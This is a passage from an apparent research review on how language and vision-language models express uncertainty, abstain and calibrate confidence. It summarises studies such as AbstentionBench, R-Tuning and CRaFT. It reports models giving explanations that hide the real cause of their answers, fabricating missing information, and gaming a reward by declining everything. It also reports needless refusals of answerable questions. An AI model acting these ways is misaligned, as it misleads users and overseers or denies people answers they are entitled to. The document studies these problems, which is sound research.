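Choosing the questions the system was most uncertain about worked worse than choosing at random. In Testoni and Fernández's study, a drawer that asked when it was uncertain drew better, but it could use each answer at once, while the system here had to learn something that would help with other pictures. A system that cannot yet count is very uncertain about counting questions and probably learns little from them. A system therefore needs different information about itself to choose what to study than to choose when to ask for help.

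Two other projects use questions in the same two ways. *Visual Curiosity* (2018) used rewards to train a program that asks questions in order to learn to recognise objects. The recognition system restarted from scratch in every training episode, so that the questions would suit systems with different levels of skill. The agent in *ELBA* (2023), which navigates and carries out tasks, considers asking a question when its uncertainty about the next action passes a threshold, and asks only if the answer would lower that uncertainty.

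These experiments leave open how well such methods would work with people. Misra and colleagues' system generated its questions in a simple programming language, and the program that answered them had exact information about what was in each picture. Once trained, the system also answered every test question, with no option to decline.

### Not seeing and not knowing

When a system works only with text, it can read every word of a question, and its errors come from what it knows or how it reasons. A picture adds another source of error, because the system may fail to make out what is there. The useful response depends on which of these has happened:

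| What is wrong | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph lacks the information | The expiry date is out of frame | Ask for another photograph |
| The system cannot make it out | A person could read the label, but the system cannot | Enlarge the label or ask a person |
| The system lacks a fact | The bridge is clearly visible, but the system does not know who designed it | Look it up |
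| The question assumes something false | "What is the woman wearing?" about a picture of a cat | Say that there is no woman |

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to identify the facts a model doesn't know. Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. The researchers used two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took a collection of factual questions about photographs and had a stronger model keep only those that had a clear picture and a precise answer and required outside knowledge. They then asked the model they were going to train each question ten times, and labelled the fact as known if at least seven replies were right.

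About 60% of the resulting questions were known and 40% unknown. The researchers trained the models on 20,000 questions to answer the known ones and say "I don't know" to the rest. One method was supervised fine-tuning on the desired replies. Three others (DPO, CPO and ORPO) were forms of preference tuning that favoured an admission over a false answer, and a right answer over a needless refusal. The table shows the results for the smaller model on 3,000 test questions, without any instruction to abstain:

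| Training | Right answers | Unknown questions declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

All the figures are shares of the whole test set, so a model that declined everything would score 40%. The untrained model declined fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it did not know. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 4 in 5, but the model also gave a quarter fewer right answers. Song and colleagues prefer ORPO because the model loses less knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning had the best total score by their measure in this setting, although that measure treats a needless refusal as just as bad as a wrong answer. The choice between the two methods depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

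The ranking changed when the prompt told the model to admit ignorance and showed it two examples. The untrained model's total rose to 57.9%, fine-tuning reached 64.4%, and CPO had the highest total, at 67.3%. For the larger model, ORPO reached 76.6% with this prompt, compared with 69.4% without training.

The models seem to have declined more readily when a photograph was bad than when they lacked a fact. On unanswerable VizWiz questions, a model given a prompt but no extra training declined about 84% of the time. On the unknown facts, the smaller model declined only 31% of the time, even with the instruction and examples. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The difference does fit the fact that people can also see blur and often mention it, but are less likely to write "I don't know" about a clear photograph of something they recognise.

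The VizWiz test counted only refusals, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. Song and colleagues scored a set of medical images the same way because they judged that the model lacks the expertise to answer reliably. The best method declined 93.9% of those questions, but this does not show whether it could tell the questions it knew from the ones it didn't. A test on school science questions, half of which the model knew, is more informative. The total score on that test rose from 56.1% with prompting alone to 63.8% with ORPO, although none of the training questions came from that collection.

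It is also unclear how well the researchers separated a lack of knowledge from a failure to recognise what a photograph showed. A stronger model rated the photographs as clear, but LLaVA may still have failed to recognise a bridge whose designer it could have named. The researchers could test this by asking the same question with the bridge's name in place of the photograph. A correct answer would show that the model had the fact but had failed to recognise the bridge.

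Recognition errors can be hard for a model to detect, because a model that mistakes one thing for another may have no uncertainty to report. The look-alike pieces in Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzle are an example.

Song and colleagues argue that their training taught the model to recognise its own limits, not just to repeat a phrase. They measured the probability it gave to the words "I don't know". Before training, the average log-probability per token was −0.88 for known facts and −0.80 for unknown ones. After ORPO, it was −0.76 and −0.63. The model became more likely to say "I don't know" in both cases, and the gap between them grew from 0.08 to 0.13. These results are consistent with some self-knowledge, but part of the gap existed before training, and a difference between averages does not show how well the model can sort individual questions.

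Because the training used a standard refusal, it also did little to teach the model to say what was missing. A blind user who hears "I don't know" cannot tell whether to take another photograph or look for the fact elsewhere. VizWiz's separate labels for poor photographs and missing content could help teach part of this distinction, but they cover only the problems that sighted workers noticed.

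## Models that copy explanations and step-by-step reasoning

The image systems replied in a word or two, but many language models write an explanation, or pages of reasoning, before they answer. A model that imitates this reasoning has more to learn from, because the reasoning can show where someone hesitated, tried another approach or noticed that information was missing.

### How a model learns to show its working

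The simplest training example of this kind is a question with a worked solution written by a person. Training applies the usual imitation loss to every step of the solution as well as to the answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on only 817 examples curated by people greatly improved a model's mathematics.

Developers now often train a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The stronger model writes long solutions, called reasoning traces, to many questions. The developer discards traces whose final answer is wrong, often has another model clean up the rest, and fine-tunes a smaller model on the result. For small models, this is cheaper than reinforcement learning and has worked better. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen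 models by fine-tuning on 600,000 reasoning traces and 200,000 other examples.

A reasoning model is trained to write long traces of step-by-step reasoning before answering. Some learn only by copying traces, while others are trained with rewards for right answers, usually after some copying.

### What a finished solution leaves out

An explanation shows how someone justified the answer they reached. It seldom shows when they would have given up, because people rarely write up attempts they abandoned.

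When developers discard wrong solutions, this omission becomes systematic. Suppose a strong model tries two problems ten times each, and solves the first problem nine times and the second once. The student is trained on nine correct solutions to the first problem and one to the second. That single solution contains no sign of the nine failed attempts. A trace that ends in "I can't work this out" doesn't match the known answer, so the developer discards it too. The training data therefore contains no abstentions, which is the worst case in the earlier arithmetic.

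Unedited traces preserve some doubt in false starts and words such as "wait", which Kim and colleagues found worth keeping when they trained a model on its own solutions. But in the filtered data, every trace that expresses doubt still ends in a right answer, so a student model could learn to express doubt and then answer regardless.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also studied self-distillation with a better-informed teacher, but in their set-up each reply ends with a confidence rating, such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher favours ratings near 1, and the student learns to copy them. With one such method, the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions rose from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 59 points to 48. The model was badly overconfident before the training,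 and the gap would have narrowed more if its stated confidence had not also risen.

Students also copy faults in the original model's confidence ratings. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared students that differed only in the confidence they were taught to state. One learned the confidence the original model stated, and another learned the estimate of a probe, a small program that reads the original model's internal activity. In the quarter of cases where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's estimate, the first student's confidence ended up 0.59 away from that estimate, while the second's stayed within 0.16 of it.

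### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A written explanation can reveal the limits of a model's knowledge only if it reflects what led to the answer, and it may not. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave reasons related to the subject and almost never mentioned the pattern.

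Reasoning models often do better than this, although the size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often such models acknowledged hints that had been inserted into their questions. One language model rated 69.7% of the cases faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and a second model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 points.

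In the same experiments, the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint far more often than their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93% of traces mentioned it and no final answers did. For two other models, about 98% of traces mentioned it, compared with 3% and 5% of answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching. Still, a user who reads only the answer would miss nearly all the acknowledgements.

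Checking whether a model mentions a hint is also an imperfect test of whether its reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. Its experiments used small chat models, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models.

Doubt expressed in a trace raises a similar problem, because the hesitant wording may itself be copied. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive each step of a trace sounded, $D$, and compared it with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, $C$:

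$$\text{Faithfulness of a step} = 1 - |D - C|$$

The researchers compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and found that the training did not by itself bring the models' wording closer to their internal confidence. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, tone followed accuracy only loosely. The model solved 63% of a set of competition problems and 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 on the first to 0.68 on the second. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways that often disagreed about the same trace, so the exact faithfulness scores deserve less weight than this comparison of accuracy and decisiveness.

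### AbstentionBench

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and sorted them into six kinds:

| Kind of question | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Whether there is life on a particular distant planet |
| False premise | When Canberra became the capital of New Zealand |
| Stale | Who holds an office that changed hands after the model's training |
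| Subjective | Which of two novels is better |
| Missing context | How much medicine to give a dog, from a dose per kilogram but no weight |
| Unclear intent | "How tall is the tower?", with no sign of which tower |

For mathematics and science, they took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question, which removed the information needed to answer it.

The 24% fall in abstention mentioned earlier comes from comparing Llama 3.3 70B with the R1-Distill model made from it, and Qwen2.5 32B with s1.1, a reasoning model made from it. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. The main text does not state whether the 24% is relative or in percentage points. If a model had declined 60% of such questions, a relative fall of 24% would leave about 46%, while a fall of 24 percentage points would leave 36%.

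Both reasoning models learned by copying traces from stronger models, so this well-known result about reasoning is really about imitation. Both started as chat models that declined to answer more often, so the training weakened a habit they already had. They also declined less often in mathematics and science, even though the copied traces had made them more accurate there. When a question lacked necessary information, they often made it up and solved the resulting problem.

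The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but it got no better at abstaining on the altered school problems and got worse at abstaining on another set of unanswerable mathematics problems. The researchers cut off the reasoning at the limit and forced a final answer, which may itself discourage a model from abstaining. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

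Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open series of models saved after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers, and preference tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions. The next stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

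### Why studies of stated confidence disagree

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on six sets of questions and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

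Zeng and colleagues found a mixture of gains and losses, although three of their models were the same as Yoon's. These were a chat model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), a model that had copied traces (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), and a model that had copied traces and then earned rewards (Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview). The table combines the calibration errors from both papers:

| Questions | Paper | Accuracy of the three models | Chat model | Copied traces | Copied traces, then rewards |
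|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Yoon | 72%, 73%, 74% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| Search questions (NonambigQA) | Yoon | 52%, 49%, 47% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Zeng | 39%, 63%, 64% | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Zeng | 10%, 66%, 51% | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| Current facts (FreshQA) | Zeng | 35%, 36%, 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
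| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Zeng | 5%, 7%, 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

Copying traces improved calibration on mathematics, science and the easier factual questions, but worsened it on the harder factual ones. On mathematics, much of the gain came from accuracy rising closer to confidence. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was higher in the copying model (about 90%) than in the chat model (about 85%). The copying model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.70 for the chat model.

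Yoon's trivia result is better evidence of a change in confidence itself, because accuracy hardly changed. The researchers attributed the change to the model exploring alternatives and backtracking. When they rewrote the reasoning traces to keep only the steps supporting the final answer, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. Removing phrases such as "I think" raised it to 0.109. A model that writes down rival answers can consider them when it rates its own, much as Kadavath's models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several samples.

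Models can pick up this habit by imitation, without further training. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary chat models a few reasoning traces from R1-Distill, and all three became better calibrated when they reasoned the same way. GLM-4's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

The two papers also asked for confidence differently. Yoon and colleagues had the models assess their confidence step by step, and had to force R1-Distill and some others to do this because they rarely did it unprompted. Zeng and colleagues mostly asked for an answer and a percentage in one reply. They left out questions that a model declined, which could have lowered the chat model's error. But on the questions that both 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the chat model's error was still lower (0.591) than that of the model that had copied traces (0.640). The difficulty of the facts and the way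 the models were asked for confidence could both help explain why the papers disagree.

Abstention changed far more than calibration did. Over the two factual sets, the chat model left 2,492 questions unattempted, the copying model 76, and the model with added rewards 63. The copying model was right on 3.7% of the questions that only it attempted, and its calibration error there was 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of about 75%. But these R1-Distill models started from base models and never had the chat model's other training. They may never have learned to decline questions, whereas the models in AbstentionBench had learned to decline and then lost that tendency.

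In DeepSeek's large models, better calibration came with less abstention. The reasoning model R1 had a lower calibration error on obscure facts than the chat model V3 (0.324 against 0.515), but it left only 81 questions unattempted, compared with 480 for V3. Yoon's measures would not reveal this drop in abstention, because those tests required an answer to every question.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured how well calibrated four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 were in absolute terms. The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, often stated confidence above 85% even when their answers were wrong. This is compatible with Yoon's results, since a model can be less overconfident than its predecessor and still be overconfident. Yoon's reasoning models also seldom gave a confidence below 55%. Mei and colleagues did not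 test matching chat models, so their results cannot show whether reasoning training caused the overconfidence.

Researchers varied how long two models reasoned. On graduate science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On obscure facts, it barely improved accuracy and increased calibration error. On questions that a model got wrong at every length, calibration error equals the model's average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer, but it can't recover a fact that the model never stored, and the extra text may still make the model more confident.

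None of these measures is the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found to lose its calibration under step-by-step reasoning.

### Separating copying from rewards

The table compares copying alone with copying followed by rewards. In Zeng's tests of the 32-billion-parameter models, the added rewards reduced the calibration error on every set of questions, but in Yoon's they slightly increased it on both factual sets. Neither paper tests rewards without copying.

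Other researchers found that training with rewards can worsen calibration and make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model for right answers increased its accuracy on graduate science questions but worsened its calibration score from 0.218 to 0.272. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also describe models becoming too confident in wrong answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reward training could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored many of those refusals with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the choice of problems and rewards is one cause of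 the harm.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared released models trained in different ways. Models trained only to copy reasoning traces, or only with rewards, tended to do worse on factual questions than their non-reasoning versions, while those trained both ways tended to do better. However, the developers also used different data, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because data, rewards and training methods all change together.

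Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, made the cleanest comparison. They trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on the same mathematics problems. One version copied correct traces from a stronger model. Another was rewarded for right answers. The third generated its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's token probabilities at each step, a method called on-policy distillation. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

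| Training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Copied traces | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewards | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The first column shows how well a model's confidence separated problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. Training on copied traces left this separation close to chance. Training with rewards reversed it, so the model was more confident before problems it then failed. But this measure uses only the first token of the reply, and may reflect how the model habitually opens a solution more than any estimate of whether it will succeed.

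The ranking changed after the models had reasoned. Keeping only the most confident solutions helped the rewarded model and hurt the two that had learned from a teacher. The copying model's confidence was still useful for spotting a failing passage, since stopping its attempts when their confidence dropped raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 19% to 27%. But its average confidence over a whole solution was a poor guide to which answer to trust.

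Li and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of copying reasoning traces from the effect of rewards, but it measures only token probabilities in mathematics. None of these studies trains the same starting model in both ways on the same problems and then compares stated confidence or abstention. Such an experiment would also need to vary the reward, because rewarding only right answers gives no credit for declining to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes rewards that also score the model's confidence.

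## Fine-tuning on examples matched to the model's own knowledge

Most of the training examples discussed so far reflected what a person or a stronger model knew. A developer can instead keep the imitation loss and change the examples to fit what the model being trained knows, as Kang and colleagues did with trivia and Song and colleagues did with questions about images.

### From test results to training examples

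The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model each question several times, often ten, drawing each reply at random from its probabilities.
3. Compare the share of right replies with a threshold.
4. At or above the threshold, keep the correct answer as the training reply. Below it, replace the answer with "I don't know". Then fine-tune the model on the result.

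Suppose a model gives ten replies to each of four questions:

| Question | Right replies | Training reply, 20% threshold | 50% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 10 | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Author of a famous novel | 7 | The author | The author | "I don't know" |
| Opening year of a bridge | 3 | The year | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Mayor of Ghent in 1931 | 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

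The threshold sets how sure the model should be before it answers, so it should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. By the rule given earlier for image systems, the threshold should be 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much. With a threshold of 20%, the bridge example trains the model to state a year that it usually gets wrong, which is the kind of example Goldberg warned about.

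Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time will give fewer than five right replies out of ten about one time in six, and a 50% threshold will then mark the question as unknown. With a single random reply, that mistake happens 40% of the time.

A developer can avoid the threshold by training the model to judge its own answers. Each example shows one of the model's answers, followed by "True" if it was right and "False" if it was wrong. The imitation loss is a proper scoring rule, so with these labels it is lowest on average when the probability the model gives to "True" matches the answer's chance of being right.

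The argument about averaging over a demonstrator's hidden knowledge changes when the labels are made from the model's own results, because the correct reply then depends on whether the model itself can answer. The model's internal activity carries some information about that. It still has to average over the remaining uncertainty, so it will sometimes bluff and sometimes decline a question it could answer.

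### The first experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on many types of arithmetic question. They measured its accuracy on each type and used that percentage as the confidence label for every answer of that type, right or wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction.

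The model's training in stating its confidence carried over only partly to new tasks. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100, its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 from a constant confidence chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the constant 0.153, so the training gave no improvement over the constant.

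Two details suggest that GPT-3 was not copying how people talk about confidence. Arbitrary labels such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 also came close to the fine-tuned version's calibration with only 50 examples in its prompt, so it probably already had much of the relevant information. But labels based on question type are crude. Lin and colleagues point out that an answer such as 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

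In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) labelled each question separately. They asked base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters every training question once. They then trained each model to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its attempt had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The "unsure" examples still contained facts that the model lacked, so the training could teach the model a fact and also to doubt it.

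The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. On subject areas missing from the training data, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On one collection of facts, the largest model's average precision was 77% after R-Tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. The middle-sized model did slightly worse with R-Tuning, at 75% compared with 78%. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these figures do not measure self-knowledge alone.

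A second version of R-Tuning chose the labels without an answer key. It sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This did better than the first version in 8 of 12 comparisons, but the even split is arbitrary. A model that could correctly answer 90% of the questions would still be trained to express doubt on half of them, and a question to which the model always gave the same wrong answer would be labelled "sure".

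Two other projects also built their training examples by asking the model each question several times. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang et al., 2023) varied the training reply according to the share of answers that were right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng et al., 2024) found that a model trained on its own "I don't know" data declined some questions it could have answered.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead trained models on answers marked right or wrong, so that they learned to judge whether an answer was correct. Training on about a thousand marked answers was enough to beat the other confidence measures they tried.

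*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar step in training Meta's chat models. Developers took passages from the pretraining data and had the model write factual questions about them. They sampled its answers to each question and had it judge them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers had the model write a refusal to use as training data. Because the questions come from the pretraining data, a wrong answer suggests that the model was trained on the fact but did not retain it.

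*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaced the sharp threshold with a graded score. The method weights each training example in proportion to how well the model already knows the answer, and it teaches the model to produce a special "I don't know" token when it doesn't know enough.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Needless refusals can sharply reduce how many questions a model answers correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report a case in which training on correctness labels cut the share of trivia questions answered correctly from 45% to 29%. One cause they identify is that a model may represent two questions almost identically but know the answer to only one. The model is then trained to answer one and refuse the other, and it cannot learn to do both.

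The paper's method, CRaFT, leaves out many of these conflicting examples. It keeps the known questions on which the model's answers agree most and the unknown ones on which they agree least. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model trained on TriviaQA and then tested on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The figures are per 100 questions.

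| Model | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Gain | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Original, told to admit ignorance | 53.9 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers | 55.0 | 38.1 | −21.8 | 21.0 | 48.5 | −11.7 |
| Fine-tuned on correctness labels | 45.4 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 25.6 | −0.1 |
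| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 0.4 |

The gain compares each model with the original refusing at random. Random refusal reduces right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so if the original gives $R_0$ right and $W_0$ wrong answers and the new model gives $R$ and $W$,

$$\text{Gain} = R - W\,\frac{R_0}{W_0}$$

On TriviaQA, training on correctness labels and CRaFT both did much better than random refusal, but each lost more than 20 right answers per 100 questions. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the original model scores 33.6, the model trained on correctness labels 32.2, and CRaFT 32.6. Training was therefore worthwhile only for a developer who would subtract more than one point for a wrong answer. CRaFT improved the trade-off between errors and refusals, but here it did so by giving fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

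Part of the problem may be the mix of examples. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answer. Suppose half of all the available questions are known, and one group of questions that look alike to the model is 70% known. Choosing examples in a 4-to-1 ratio makes each unknown question count four times as much, so the best imitator gives "I don't know" a probability of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.3}{4 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

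for every question in the group. A system that outputs the likeliest reply then declines all of them, including the 70% it knows. A developer could reduce this effect by keeping the natural proportions.

The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined training to admit ignorance with training to refuse dangerous requests. When the safety training came first, the models lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Training them to admit ignorance first largely avoided this.

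### Labels that go out of date

The "I don't know" labels are based on what a model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. To measure this change, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 on questions it already answered well. Its scores then rose on 69% of the MMLU multiple-choice questions where it had scored below 0.5. Training with the original labels would still have taught the model to decline questions it was getting better at answering.

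That figure probably overstates the problem because it includes any improvement, however small. Also, the score on MMLU was the probability of the correct letter, which can rise when a model learns the format. On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce the answer itself, only 12 to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved. CRaFT drops "I don't know" examples for questions on which the model is improving. On the tests closest to the training data, dropping them raised the gain in three of four comparisons, including from 12.8 to 21.5 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA.

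### Transfer to new subjects

The last column of the table shows that the training can transfer poorly. On Natural Questions, the model trained on correctness labels did no better than the original model would have done by refusing at random, and telling the original to admit ignorance worked better. The trained model refused more often but was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers gave an even lower score, −11.7, so some of the damage came from fine-tuning on trivia, with or without correctness labels.

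Transfer was better on multiple-choice questions. After training on MMLU with correctness labels, the same model gained 12.2 on a set of school science questions, and with CRaFT it gained 21.4. With only an instruction, it gained 5.6. Recognising a poor set of options may depend less on the subject than recognising a missing fact does. More varied training data can also help. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning did on a sixth dataset left out of training.

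### Hard for this model or hard for everyone

Almost any model would struggle to name the mayor of Ghent in 1931. A model trained to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed could therefore learn to say it whenever a question sounds obscure, without learning anything specific about its own knowledge. This rule would still prevent many errors, but it would fail when the model knows an obscure fact or doesn't know a familiar-sounding one.

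The labels make a model more likely to learn such a rule. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions that their much smaller models had got right and wrong. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions the smaller models had got wrong. So even labels made for one model largely mark questions that are also hard for other models. The small differences between Kadavath's two models on P(IK) also suggest this.

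Lin and colleagues checked whether a simple formula based only on the type of operation, the number of digits and the way the numbers were written could explain their results. GPT-3's Brier score on multiplication and division was 0.127, clearly better than the formula's 0.177. On questions with several right answers, the scores were almost the same, at 0.290 for GPT-3 and 0.297 for the formula. GPT-3 had learned more than these three cues, but it could still have used subtler signs of difficulty.

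Kapoor and colleagues found that a model trained to judge answers could also estimate when other models would be right. This is useful in practice, but a model relying on how hard questions are in general would show the same pattern. Accuracy alone doesn't establish self-knowledge either, because a model can describe itself correctly without its description depending on the internal state in question (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

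A more direct test would train one copy of a model on labels from its own answers and another on labels from a different model of equal accuracy. If the copies abstained equally well, matching the labels to the model would have added little beyond information about which questions are generally difficult. Kang and colleagues' experiments with random labels do not provide this test, because those labels contained no information about difficulty either.

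### A measure that ignores the habit of saying yes

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to measure self-knowledge more strictly. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The hit rate is how often it said "yes" about questions it got right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it said "yes" about questions it got wrong. Their measure is

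$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0. The researchers treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

The usual alternative is the share of questions on which the yes-or-no reply correctly predicts whether the model gets the question right. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, scored 90.7% on that measure, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always answering "yes". The same was true of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the stricter measure, the three models scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

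The study's main training method is an evolution strategy rather than imitation. In each of 750 rounds, it makes 32 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each on 256 questions, and moves the model's weights towards those of the better copies. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for correctly judging whether it knew the answer. When the researchers rewarded only the judgement, the model at first learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which made its claims of ignorance correct.

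For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published figures imply that, before training, the model output "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%. The share of questions it answered correctly also rose, from 36% to 51%. The improvement carried over to a prompt that invited the reply "I don't know", although training had never used that prompt.

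Park and colleagues compared several training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model:

| Training | $d'_{\text{type2}}$ | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Imitation of yes-or-no labels from its own results | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| Kapoor and colleagues' method | 0.43 | 41.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.31 | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.70 | 42.8% |
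| Evolution strategy | 0.93 | 41.9% |

In the second row, the researchers tested the model again for every batch of training examples, so the labels could not go out of date. Imitation still improved self-knowledge only modestly, and it lowered accuracy by about four points. Outdated labels therefore cannot be the only reason that matched examples have limited effects.

They also ran R-Tuning on the base version of this model. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning was designed to improve, rose from 15% to 93%. But $d'_{\text{type2}}$ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, and the share of right answers halved to 21%. The model's yes-or-no replies about whether it knew the answer matched whether it answered correctly 78.5% of the time, slightly less than the 78.8% it would have scored by always replying "no". It had apparently learned to reply "no" almost every time when asked in a new way, so the negative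 $d'_{\text{type2}}$ is based on very few "yes" replies.

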